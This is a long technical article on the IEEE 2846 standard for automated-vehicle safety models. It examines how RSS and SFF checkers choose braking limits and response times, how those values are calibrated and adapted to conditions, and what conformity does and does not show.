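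The standard concerns only "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition leaves out a car that stops instantly on an empty road, because no brakes can do that. But it sets no threshold for how rare an event must be before a developer may ignore it. Cars sometimes run into stationary lorries, and accident statistics can measure how often, so on a strict reading these crashes are reasonably foreseeable, although RSS doesn't allow for such a sudden stop.

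The working group's web page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, lists two further limits. The standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios, and it doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, so a vehicle could conform and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

### The scenarios and the assumed quantities

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) describes the method behind the list. For each scenario and type of road user, the method keeps only the motion properties that could bring that road user closer to the ego vehicle, and gives each one a limit. For example, sideways acceleration matters for a car in the next lane because it could move the car towards the ego vehicle.

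The working group's overview presents seven scenarios, which all apply to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. All except the crossing scenario also apply to vehicles.

| Scenario | What the developer must assume about the other road user |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle follows another road user | Maximum braking |
| Ego vehicle drives next to another road user | Limits on sideways speed, acceleration and braking, heading, drift within the lane, and response time |
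| Ego vehicle drives between two others | For the one in front, maximum braking; for the one behind, maximum acceleration, minimum braking and response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses the road | Limits on speed, acceleration and braking in both directions, heading and how fast it changes, drift, and response time |
| Ego vehicle's path briefly crosses that of an oncoming road user, as in overtaking | Limits on speed, acceleration and braking along the road, drift, and response time |
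| Junction with everyone in view | The same quantities as for a crossing pedestrian |
| Junction with hidden road users | The same quantities as for a crossing pedestrian |

At junctions, a safety model assumes both an upper and a lower limit on how hard a crossing car brakes, because the car may stop in the ego vehicle's path if it brakes hard, or fail to stop before reaching that path if it brakes gently.

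The junction scenarios include road users who ignore the right of way, and the crossing scenario includes pedestrians who walk against a red light. The crossing scenario begins when the pedestrian is already on the road or stepping onto the crossing, and at that point RSS also requires the car to respond. While the pedestrian is still waiting, RSS lets a car with a green light pass at normal speed. The scenario doesn't cover whether the car should have slowed down earlier.

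The overview describes the seven scenarios as a non-exhaustive set of building blocks for more complex ones. A cut-in, for instance, has no scenario of its own; in the scenario with a neighbouring road user, the neighbour stays in its own path.

### Car following in RSS and SFF

*Example Applications of IEEE Std 2846-2022 to Formal Safety-Related Models* (IEEE, 2023), a white paper that accompanies the standard, explains how several formal models use the assumptions. IEEE's *February 2024 Status Report* (2024) gives the number as three. For cars in a single lane, the definitions of RSS and SFF are enough to match each assumption to a parameter.

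| Assumption | Parameter in RSS | Parameter in SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum braking of the road user in front | *B*, which sets the front car's shortest stopping distance | The hardest braking schedule, which sets the nearest stopping point in its claimed set |
| Minimum braking of the road user behind | *b*, which sets the rear car's longest stopping distance | The gentlest braking schedule, which sets the furthest stopping point in its claimed set |
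| Maximum acceleration of the road user behind | *a*, which applies during the response time | None in the basic rule |
| Response time of the road user behind | ρ | None in the basic rule, but an implementer can enlarge the claimed set |

RSS has a parameter for each of the four assumptions. An SFF checker that makes no allowance for other drivers' delays seems to leave out two of the four when another car is behind the ego vehicle. Its developers would have to enlarge the claimed sets or cover the missing assumptions with another model.

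When the ego vehicle is following, the standard covers only *B*, the maximum braking of the car in front, because the other three RSS parameters describe the ego vehicle itself. Two manufacturers can therefore agree on everything the standard lists and still keep very different distances. At 30 m/s, with *B* at 8 m/s², a manufacturer that relies on its own car braking at 4 m/s² gets the base-case safe distance of 79.1 m, while one that relies on 6 m/s² gets 39.1 m.

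The assumptions about the road user behind apply when the ego vehicle is in front, but a model can take account of them with little change to how the ego vehicle drives. RSS, for example, still allows the ego vehicle to brake at 8 m/s² when someone is close behind.

### No numbers

The standard gives its limits as symbols. It requires a developer to assume a maximum deceleration for the car in front, for example, but doesn't set its value. Certad and colleagues had to extract values from recorded traffic before they could use the method.

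IEEE's overview cites two regulations as precedents for stating assumptions. A German regulation lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classifies any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. According to the overview, this second rule also defines what is reasonably foreseeable. That claim is doubtful, because the 5 m/s² threshold applies to the automated vehicle's own braking, not to what other drivers might do.

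Suppose one manufacturer assumes the car in front brakes at no more than 5 m/s² and another assumes 10 m/s². With the other base-case parameters unchanged, their safe distances at 30 m/s are 45.4 m and 90.4 m. The standard contains no numerical limits for either value to break. A regulator therefore can't tell from a claim of conformity which of two vehicles keeps the longer gap, or whether either gap is long enough. The regulator would need the values themselves, including those the standard doesn't cover.

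### Measured values for road users

The working group published another white paper in April 2022, days after the standard, to help developers find values. IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) surveys standards, regulations and scientific studies of how road users move. According to the overview, it covers 30 documents, summarises values for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and records each study's conditions, such as country, road type, weather and sample size. It also discusses research gaps, including places and types of vulnerable road user that few studies cover.

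The overview reproduces some of the pedestrian speeds. The last column of the table below shows how far each person could move while a car brakes from 50 km/h to a stop at 4 m/s², which takes about 3.5 seconds.

| Pedestrian | Highest speed reported | Distance covered while the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, in a laboratory | 1.8 m/s | 6 m |
| Jogging, in a laboratory | 4.0 m/s | 14 m |
| Jaywalking at a junction | 4.6 m/s | 16 m |
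| Running, jaywalking at a junction | 12.4 m/s | 43 m |

If an SFF checker allows for people running in any direction, the width of pavement it has to monitor depends on which of these speeds it assumes. At 1.8 m/s, it can ignore most people more than 6 m from the car's path. At 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters, the car would have to slow down for almost everyone on a city street.

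Average speeds are much lower. In one study of jaywalkers at junctions, the maximum was 4.6 m/s and the average was 1.8 m/s. A checker that assumed the average would underestimate the speed of many people in that study, but the highest speed ever measured is also a poor limit. Developers can use the review to see how fast people have moved, but they still have to decide how much of that range to allow for.

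### Guidance on choosing values

IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice published on 28 April 2025, gives developers a procedure for this decision (IEEE, 2025). It covers finding the scenarios and road users that matter in a given place, choosing values and updating them as a scenario develops, and validating the choice.

A checker needs to update its assumptions when, for example, a car cuts in on the motorway. While the car is alongside, its sideways speed and acceleration matter most. Once it is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, the important limit is how hard it might brake. Both matter during the manoeuvre, so the checker needs a rule for when to apply each limit. The values may also change, as a developer might assume a higher sideways speed for a driver who has already started to move across than for one holding the middle of the lane.

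Under the recommended practice, validation examines how the safety model behaves with the chosen values. For example, a developer could replay recorded traffic through an RSS checker with the front car's maximum braking set first to 6 m/s² and then to 8 m/s². The developer would count how often the checker braked unnecessarily and how often real cars braked harder than the assumed maximum. The method is sensible, but its result depends on how many failures the developer will accept. The project description, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, refers only to "different kinds of performance targets of interest". It also states that compliance doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system.

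An annex to IEEE 2846 suggests using the assumptions to generate tests in simulation. Engineers take a scenario from the standard, set a range for each quantity, exclude physically impossible combinations and pick values from what remains. If the ranges come from the same assumptions as the checker, the tests won't cover cases that violate those assumptions. For example, if both use 5 m/s² as the maximum braking of the front car, no test will include a front car that brakes at 8 m/s².

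### The 2026 amendment

The working group's amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and types of road user. According to the project description, the new scenarios involve changes in the road, such as merging lanes, and specific behaviour by other road users, such as changing lane. The amendment also explains how to combine simple scenarios into complex ones. Like the original standard, it doesn't specify how the ego vehicle should behave.

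The lane-change scenario fills an important gap, since cut-ins are among the cases where RSS and SFF give different results. But the amendment won't settle which result is right, because even if it requires both models to assume that a neighbouring vehicle may move sideways at a certain speed, they could still differ on who has to brake.

The approved draft, IEEE (2026), is 26 pages long and has a publication date of 10 March 2026. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) said that the draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. IEEE's catalogue still lists the amendment as an approved draft, and the working group's web page lists it as "pending publication", but neither entry is dated.

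### From RSS to a neutral standard

Intel, which owned RSS developer Mobileye, provided the IEEE 2846 working group's first chair, Jack Weast, and the group held its kickoff meeting on 30 January 2020, according to IEEE's list of the group's documents. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, published in 2019, suggested that putting RSS into an IEEE standard might vindicate Mobileye in its dispute with NVIDIA.

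IEEE's *July – December 2020 Status Report* (2021) describes a review of RSS, SFF, a method called Rulebooks that ranks driving rules by priority, and other models. The IEEE 2846 working group drew up a list of attributes these models share, which appears in a non-binding part of the final standard. Two of the attributes show the influence of RSS. One is that a model "defines proper responses", and the other is that it distinguishes the road user who starts a hazardous situation from the one who responds. The status report cautions that the list might be different for machine-learned models, since all the models reviewed used formal methods.

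Weast stepped down in 2022 when he took a new position at Intel. IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022) lists Francesca Favaro of Waymo as acting chair and Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary. Gay later became chair, and by May 2026 Favaro was leading the group again as interim chair. The eight active voting members in May 2026 were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, NVIDIA, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Intel and Mobileye were not among them.

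Tom's Hardware also reported that China's transport ministry planned to use RSS as the framework for a forthcoming safety standard, but the report doesn't establish that China adopted such a standard.

### What conformity shows

Critics can object that conformance shows only that a developer's model considers the right quantities, not that it uses the right values. The standard's overview supports the first half of this objection, because it lists seven kinds of verification, from formal methods to tests on public roads, but defines no specific pass/fail criteria.

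*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) points out that IEEE 2846 prescribes neither a conformity assessment procedure nor the behaviour expected of the ego vehicle, and doesn't guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with each other. The paper illustrates the general problem with points on a plane. Suppose two points are safe together if they are at most 1 m apart, and a regulator accepts any point within 1 m of a reference point. Two accepted points on opposite sides of the reference can be 2 m apart, so they aren't safe with each other even though each is safe with the reference.

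The same can happen with two cars whose developers have considered every assumption in the standard. Suppose the rear car's developer assumes that cars in front brake at no more than 5 m/s², so the rear car follows at 45.4 m when both are travelling at 30 m/s. The front car then brakes at 8 m/s², which the standard doesn't forbid. If the rear car does the least its own RSS limits allow, it hits the front car at 16.4 m/s (59 km/h).

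Li and colleagues propose that a regulator publish a set of reference vehicles, and that each developer test only against these. The test would have to guarantee that any two vehicles that pass are safe with each other. In their example with points, adding references leaves fewer points that are safe with every reference, but more of those points are certain to be safe with each other.

Two reference cars might be enough for simple car following: one that brakes at 10 m/s², and one that follows at exactly the distance needed to avoid hitting a front car braking at that rate. A new vehicle would have to avoid hitting the first and avoid being hit by the second. Any two vehicles that passed both tests could follow each other safely, because both would respect the same limit. A regulator could get the same result by setting the number directly, as the German regulation does. The proposal would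 be more useful for complex interactions where no single number is enough, but Li and colleagues have so far tried the theory only on a chain of braking vehicles and a simulated warehouse.

The working group has reasons for leaving out numbers. In *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, Weast told Fierce Electronics that the standard is a "minimum bar and baseline" for governments, which can then write rules to suit their localities. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), on RSS in practice, likewise describes the parameters as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Since drivers and road surfaces differ, these are good reasons not to set one number for the whole world, but they are weaker reasons for letting each developer choose its own number on the same road.

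The group's early aims were also more ambitious than the eventual standard. Its July 2020 slides, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*, asked what maximum braking an automated vehicle should assume for a leading car, and said that industry and government must agree on such assumptions. The standard specifies which assumptions developers must make but not their values. The later overview nevertheless claims that "only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk". This overstates what the standard provides, because the amount of risk depends largely on those values.

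Conformity still excludes some bad models. Time to collision, for example, does not account for the maximum braking of the car in front, so a checker that used only this measure would omit the one assumption that the standard requires for car following. An assessor could find this fault without knowing any of the developer's numbers.

A badly chosen value is harder to find, even when it comes from real traffic. In nearly three hours of recordings from a university campus, Certad and colleagues found no car that braked harder than about 2 m/s² with another car behind it. If a developer used that figure as *B* and kept the other base-case parameters, the RSS formula would give a safe distance of zero at 50 km/h.

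## Choosing response times and braking limits

IEEE 2846 leaves developers to choose the response time and two braking limits for an RSS checker. In the base case, the safe distance for two cars at 30 m/s is 79.1 m. The table changes one value at a time. The last column shows how many cars an hour could use one lane if every car were 5 m long and followed at exactly the safe distance.

| Change from the base case | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
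|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 m | 1,284 |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 102.8 m | 1,002 |
| Minimum braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | 39.1 m | 2,450 |
| Maximum braking of 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 90.4 m | 1,132 |
| Maximum braking of 6 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 60.4 m | 1,652 |
| No acceleration during the response time instead of 2 m/s² | 71.3 m | 1,416 |

At the Highway Code's two-second gap, the lane would carry about 1,660 cars an hour.

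The safe distance is more sensitive to the minimum braking limit than to the maximum. Raising the minimum from 4 to 5 m/s² shortens the distance by 24 m, while raising the maximum from 8 to 9 m/s² lengthens it by only 6 m. Braking distance is inversely proportional to deceleration, so the same change has a larger effect on the car that brakes more gently. SFF is just as sensitive to the minimum braking limit.

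The response time matters relatively more at town speeds, because the distance covered before braking grows in proportion to speed while braking distances grow with its square. Doubling the response time from 0.5 s to 1 s raises the safe distance at 50 km/h from 22.9 m to 34.4 m, an increase of 50%, compared with 30% at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

### Caution against traffic flow

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Assuming a high maximum braking rate for the front car covers more of what drivers might do, but makes the ego vehicle very defensive. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². With that value, the safe distance is 97.9 m. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the ego vehicle would have to drop back each time.

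The minimum braking describes the ego vehicle, so raising it to 6 m/s² halves the gap without any new assumption about other drivers. But an ego vehicle that follows at 39.1 m may have to brake at 6 m/s² or harder when the car in front brakes hard, which gives the driver behind less time to react.

Suppose a driver is 30 m behind the ego vehicle, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and the driver takes 1.5 s to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 16.5 m. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver hits it at a closing speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h). A long gap in front of the ego vehicle lets it brake more gently, which also protects the people behind it.

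Qi and colleagues use this effect in a strategy for mixed traffic. According to *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024), the automated vehicle keeps an extra gap and prepares to brake moderately to compensate for human errors. This leads to fewer rear-end collisions, but the extra gap reduces road capacity and so worsens the conflict with traffic flow.

### The assumed acceleration

RSS assumes that the rear car accelerates throughout its response time. This adds only 7.9 m in the base case, but the effect grows quickly with the response time. In Intel's example of city driving, two cars travel at 50 km/h and the response time is 2 s. The safe distance is about 40 m if the rear car holds its speed and about 80 m if it accelerates at 4 m/s², which brings it to 79 km/h before it brakes. Intel therefore suggests limiting the assumed acceleration so that the car never exceeds the speed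 limit. Even 40 m is well above the 25 m given by the usual German rule, which takes half the speed in km/h as the distance in metres.

A modified model called RSS_X replaces the assumed acceleration with the car's acceleration in the previous time step, if that was positive, and adds a fixed standstill gap. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) compares RSS_X with the original in car-following scenarios from Shanghai freeways. Its premise is that the original is overly conservative and that the distance can shrink without a loss of safety. For a car holding its speed in the base case, the RSS_X distance would be 71.3 m plus the standstill gap.

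Intel considered a similar change for its library, based on whether the ego vehicle is planned to accelerate, but decided against it for two reasons. The checker would have to account for every acceleration, including unintended ones such as rolling down a slope. And if a regulator adopted the RSS formulas as law, the full distance would apply even when no acceleration was planned. The first objection is weaker for a checker that can limit the planner's acceleration, since it can then hold the vehicle to the lower acceleration it assumes, apart from control errors.

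*Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* (Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2022) uses such knowledge more carefully. It proves that any acceleration curve that never falls below the car's real one gives a safe distance. The curve can be simple, and the closer it is to the real one, the shorter the distance.

Their method also handles brakes that take time to reach full force. Suppose the ego vehicle's brakes need 0.4 s after the 0.5 s response time. The most pessimistic assumption, that the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for all 0.9 s, gives a required distance of 98.0 m. If engineers can guarantee that the car stops accelerating after 0.5 s, the distance falls to 91.5 m. If they can also guarantee that the deceleration builds up steadily over the 0.4 s, it falls to 88.4 m. All three distances are longer than the 79.1 m calculated without the brake delay, so leaving the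 delay out of the response time is a more serious mistake than assuming too much acceleration.

### When the ego vehicle has the better brakes

The proof of the RSS formula assumes that the rear car's minimum braking is below the front car's maximum braking. A developer who trusts the ego vehicle's brakes, or believes that a lorry ahead has poor ones, may choose values that violate this assumption.

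In the earlier example, with a car braking at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s behind one braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s, the formula asks for 6.25 m. With that gap, the cars collide after 0.73 s at a closing speed of 7.1 m/s (25 km/h). The gap they need is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the difference in braking:

d = (30 − 20)² / (2 × (8 − 4)) = 12.5 m

A response time reduces the error. The next table adds the base-case acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response time.

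| Response time | RSS formula | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 25.3 m | 26.9 m |
| 1 s | 45.0 m | 45.0 m |

With a longer delay, the rear car is faster and the front car slower when the rear car starts to brake. In this example, with a delay of 1 s or more, the front car stops first, so comparing the stopping points is enough again. The problem therefore mainly affects automated vehicles with fast computers and good brakes, which are the most likely to use RSS.

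The original paper's definition of a safe distance is still correct in these cases, because it requires that the cars never collide. But Hasuo also assumes that the rear car has the weaker braking, calling this "crucial", and the machine-checked proof by Strauss and Mitsch has the same precondition. These proofs are sound, but they don't cover a checker whose settings break this assumption.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found the problem while modelling the formula, and extended the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. When the rear car has better brakes and is moving faster than the front car at the end of its response time, they add how much the gap shrinks during the response time to how much it shrinks from then until the speeds are equal. They use this sum if it is larger than the distance from the original formula.

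Sidorenko and colleagues showed that the extension omits the condition that the front car must still be moving when the speeds become equal. In their example, the front car travels at 18 m/s and the rear car at 15 m/s, with a response time of 2 s and an acceleration of 3 m/s². The extended formula gives a minimum gap of 38.2 m, although 32.2 m is enough. These figures match braking of 4 m/s² for the front car and 6 m/s² for the rear one. With those values, the equations give equal speeds only when both cars are reversing at 12 m/s, which braking cannot cause. The error makes the vehicle too cautious, so it does not reduce safety. Sidorenko and colleagues published a formula that includes the missing condition and covers every combination of braking values.

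SFF doesn't have this problem, because it compares the claimed sets at every moment until both cars have stopped. In the example without delay, the sets touch at 12.5 m.

Even the corrected formula gives unrealistic distances if the braking value is poorly chosen. With a maximum braking of 2 m/s², taken from the campus recordings by Certad and colleagues, it gives a safe distance of 1.5 m at 50 km/h instead of zero. This is mathematically correct but still absurdly short for a gap in traffic.

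### Fitting the values to recorded driving

Many researchers have tried to find suitable values by studying how people drive. They take speeds and gaps from recorded traffic and look for parameters that make RSS agree with normal driving as closely as possible without giving up its protection.

Naumann and colleagues chose parameters for RSS using highD, a set of vehicle movements recorded by drones on German motorways. According to Lin and colleagues, the resulting parameter sets allow thorough safety checks without impeding traffic. Königshof, Oboril and colleagues (2022) studied overtaking, where the sideways limits also matter, in *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways*.

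Other studies use naturalistic driving data, recorded in ordinary drivers' cars during everyday trips. *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, fits the model to such data for one car following another. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) tests RSS and a modified version on 6,146 car-following scenarios from Shanghai, separating 5,923 normal scenarios from 223 safety-critical ones. The separation is useful because a shorter following distance will almost always look better in normal traffic, and any harm it does will appear mainly in the 3.6% of scenarios that are safety-critical.

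The Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM) in Arizona wants to set values for a group of safety measures. IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes a project to find the most representative values in existing American driving data. The project draws on RSS, and Mobileye is a member of the institute.

The weakness of fitting these parameters to human driving data is that people often follow too closely. In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues treat naturalistic data as showing what drivers consider safe and comfortable. But drivers can feel comfortable at a distance too short to avoid a crash if the car in front brakes hard.

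Suppose many drivers in a recording follow one second behind the car in front, which is 30 m at 30 m/s. To make RSS accept this gap, a developer could leave the other base-case values alone and lower the front car's maximum braking to 4.3 m/s². But if the front car braked at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle responded as badly as its limits allow, they would collide at a closing speed of 16 m/s (57 km/h). The developer could instead raise the ego vehicle's minimum braking to 6.8 m/s². That would be more honest, because engineers can test whether the vehicle's own brakes achieve it.

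The argument for calibrating a checker on recorded human driving is that people who follow at one second rarely crash. Drivers look past the car in front and often see the reason for braking before it brakes, and cars seldom brake at 8 m/s² on a motorway. The RSS formula accounts for neither. The drawback is that a learned planner trained on human driving has probably picked up the same short gaps, and a checker calibrated on similar recordings will approve them, even though they are where the planner most needs correcting.

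Recordings are a better guide to how much a setting will disturb traffic than to how hard a car can brake. If a checker would intervene against half the drivers in a normal recording, it will be hard to use on that road. In a 2019 analysis of traffic throughput that Koopman and colleagues cite, Mattas compared RSS with human drivers for various values of the RSS parameters. Sidorenko and colleagues cite simulation studies in which badly chosen parameters made the distance unnecessarily long and the road less efficient.

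### Slopes, bends, tyres and brakes

Even a well-chosen value is accurate only under certain conditions. Koopman and colleagues list what changes a car's real braking limit. Weast, one of those colleagues, worked at Intel, which also paid for the research, so this criticism comes partly from the company that promoted RSS.

Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake, and gravity reduces its deceleration further on a downhill slope. If the ego vehicle can brake at 4 m/s² on a level wet road, it can brake at only about 3.4 m/s² on a 6% downhill grade. The braking of a front car with better tyres would drop from 8 to 7.4 m/s². The safe distance at 30 m/s then rises from 79.1 m to about 95 m, because the slope lengthens the ego vehicle's braking distance more than the front car's.

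Cornering also uses up grip. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car at 30 m/s needs 1.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If its tyres can provide 4 m/s² in total, about 3.6 m/s² is left for braking at first, and more becomes available as the car slows.

The ego vehicle may also brake less effectively if its brakes overheat, get wet in a puddle or wear out, or if its tyres are cold or have shallow tread. The car in front may brake harder than expected if its owner has fitted better brakes or stickier tyres. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that some on public roads probably do. Some tyres grip well enough to exceed 1 g, so a proof can rely on that limit only if someone also restricts which tyres people fit.

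Two cars on the same stretch of road may have different grip. In snow, the front car can brake hard on a cleared wheel track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. A weather report for the whole road doesn't show this difference, because grip depends on the surface under each tyre during the stop.

A table in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* shows how far these differences move the safe distance. Both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 0.3 g during it. Each figure covers the worst case within its range. These are some of the values:

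| Ego vehicle's minimum braking | Front car brakes at up to 0.3 g | Front car brakes at 0.7 to 1.0 g | Front car may exceed 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 621.0 m | 695.3 m | 727.2 m |
| 0.4 to 0.5 g | 5.2 m | 70.3 m | 102.2 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 2.2 m | 40.5 m | 72.4 m |
| More than 1 g | 1.4 m | 16.7 m | 48.6 m |

An ego vehicle that always prepared for the worst case would stay more than 700 m behind the car in front, even on a dry summer day. The last column puts no upper limit on the front car's braking, so its figures are for a front car that stops instantly.

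The shortest distances are as worrying as the longest. The checker would allow an ego vehicle at 90 km/h to follow 2.2 m behind another car if it classified the road as slippery under the front car but not under the ego vehicle. If the front car then reached dry road before braking, the ego vehicle would have almost no room. The 2.2 m distance is correct only if the conditions stay the same until both cars have stopped.

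In some conditions, no following distance is enough. Koopman and colleagues describe a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The car in front slides down one side, up the other and back down, while the ego vehicle slides towards it from behind. They admit this sounds extreme, but cars and lorries do slide backwards down icy hills.

### Human response times

Engineers can set the ego vehicle's response time by measuring how long its sensors, computer and brakes take and adding a margin. RSS also needs a response time for other drivers, for example when one is approaching in the ego vehicle's lane. Published values differ widely, and the table applies each one to the rear car in the base case.

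| Source | Response time | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hasuo, as an example | 0.3 s | 69.9 m |
| Lin and colleagues, for automated vehicles | 0.83 s | 94.6 m |
| Intel, for the ego vehicle | 1 s | 102.8 m |
| Intel, for all other road users | 2 s | 152.3 m |

Lin and colleagues use a response time of 0.83 s, which is an average from trials in California. Hasuo defines the response time as the longest that the rear vehicle might take to respond, and the proof depends on this maximum. A vehicle that takes 0.83 s on average must sometimes take longer, and a safe distance calculated from the average doesn't cover those occasions.

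Intel's library cannot detect whether another car has a human driver, so it treats every other car as human-driven and sets the response time to 2 s. For two cars meeting head-on at 30 m/s, raising the other driver's response time from 0.5 s to 2 s lengthens the safe distance from 310.8 m to about 384 m.

Researchers at Waymo, including Johan Engström, argue that no single number can describe human response times, because how soon a driver responds depends on how the situation develops. A driver who sees brake lights come on in a slowing queue is already half expecting to brake. When a car drifts slowly out of its lane, the danger has no clear starting point, so it is not obvious when to start measuring the response time.

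RSS avoids part of this criticism because it needs only a limit on response time that drivers rarely exceed, not a prediction of how fast a particular driver will respond. It also counts that time from the moment the gap becomes too small, which anyone with the right measurements can calculate. But a limit that covers a distracted driver is very long for an attentive one. If a crash investigator uses the same limit to assign blame, an attentive driver who waits almost 2 s has done nothing wrong under RSS, although most people would disagree.

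### Comparison with UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to help decide which crashes a person could have prevented, so that an automated system can be expected to prevent them too. The modelled driver takes 0.4 s to recognise a risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

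The regulation's driver responds in 1.15 s, more than twice the RSS base-case value. Yet at 30 m/s the driver needs a gap of only about 46 m to avoid hitting a front car that brakes at 8 m/s², compared with 79.1 m under RSS. The gap is shorter because the driver makes an emergency stop, whereas RSS relies on braking at only 4 m/s².

A checker with the base-case settings therefore keeps a longer gap than the regulation's driver would need. RSS compares less well in a cut-in. The regulation's driver starts to assess the risk once the other car has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, and then brakes. Under the ordinary RSS rules, the driver cutting in must respond, and the ego vehicle has to brake only when the duty to evade applies, a duty that Intel's library leaves out.

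The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has compared RSS with the regulation's driver models and developed its own model, the Fuzzy Safety Model. This model grades danger on a scale, so it can brake gently at first and harder as the danger grows. RSS uses a single threshold. Once the response time has passed, it requires braking of at least 4 m/s² if the gap is just below the safe distance, and none if the gap is just above it. A graded response is more comfortable and closer to how good drivers behave, but a single threshold suits a checker better because a checker must either accept or reject a proposal.

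### Adapting the values to the road

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads and for robotic cars, which can respond faster and brake more effectively than typical human drivers. It is difficult to know which values apply at a given moment.

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it may drive. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing it into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. One region might cover flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another any hill with patches of ice. Each region has fixed limits on braking and friction, so engineers can prove that the RSS distance is safe within it and test the region's worst case on a track. Onboard software then identifies which region the vehicle is in.

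The vehicle can change region before conditions change. For example, if the air is close to freezing and a bridge is ahead, it can switch to the settings for ice before it detects any. It can also brake lightly from time to time to check that its brakes still work as expected. It can keep short distances in common, well-understood conditions and use cautious settings in unusual ones until engineers have studied them.

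This doesn't remove the uncertainty, as Koopman and colleagues acknowledge. The proof still holds within each region, but the vehicle may choose the wrong region. They left the mathematics of that choice to future work. They refuse to put probabilities into the RSS formula because doing so could undo the benefit of having a proof. Bernhard and colleagues do include probabilities, letting engineers choose the acceptable probability of keeping too short a distance. The two approaches may differ less in practice than they seem to, since there is also some probability of choosing the wrong region and therefore keeping too short a distance.

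A vehicle could also adjust the values continuously. Li, Wu and colleagues argue in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving* that RSS with fixed settings can be either unsafe or inefficient, and they propose a version that adapts its parameters to the situation and accounts for perception risks. The car in front could also help by sending messages that report how hard it can brake or that it is braking. Koopman and colleagues would use such messages only as evidence about which region applies, because the messages may be wrong or missing.

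Estimates of how hard the vehicle in front can brake need particular care. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a lorry at 25 m/s, relies on its own braking of 6 m/s² and estimates that the lorry can brake at no more than 5 m/s². With the other base-case values, the corrected formula gives a safe distance of 7.0 m. If the lorry can brake at 7 m/s², the safe distance is 24.4 m, so the ego vehicle is about 17 m too close and cannot detect the error until the lorry brakes. A sensible design would use estimates mainly to lengthen the distance, for example when the vehicle detects rain, and require much stronger evidence before shortening it.

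### Values set by regulators

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response times and braking limits, because these values specify what drivers may assume about each other. Common values would also keep one manufacturer's car from braking harder than another's is designed to allow for.

The maximum braking is the hardest to regulate. In RSS, it is both a limit the front car must obey and an assumption the car behind relies on. A driver who brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child violates a limit of 8 m/s². From 50 km/h, a car stops in 9.6 m at 10 m/s² and in 12.1 m at 8 m/s², a difference that could determine whether it hits the child. Intel questions whether it would be tolerable to forbid cars from braking as hard as they physically can. Koopman and colleagues similarly argue that building a limit into the brakes would lengthen stopping distances and cause more crashes of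 other kinds.

A regulator could avoid this by treating the number only as the hardest braking that a following car must be ready for, as Germany does with its limit of 10 m/s². Drivers could still brake harder in an emergency without being punished, but the guarantee would not cover the few who did.

Fixing the maximum braking would not be enough, because each manufacturer would still choose the minimum braking of its own vehicles. With the maximum at 10 m/s², raising the minimum from 4 m/s² to 6 m/s² would shorten the gap at 30 m/s from 90.4 m to 50.3 m. A regulator could accept the shorter gap if the manufacturer shows that the vehicle can reach 6 m/s² on a wet road with worn tyres and a full load, and lengthens the gap whenever the vehicle cannot.

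## What tests of checked planners have found

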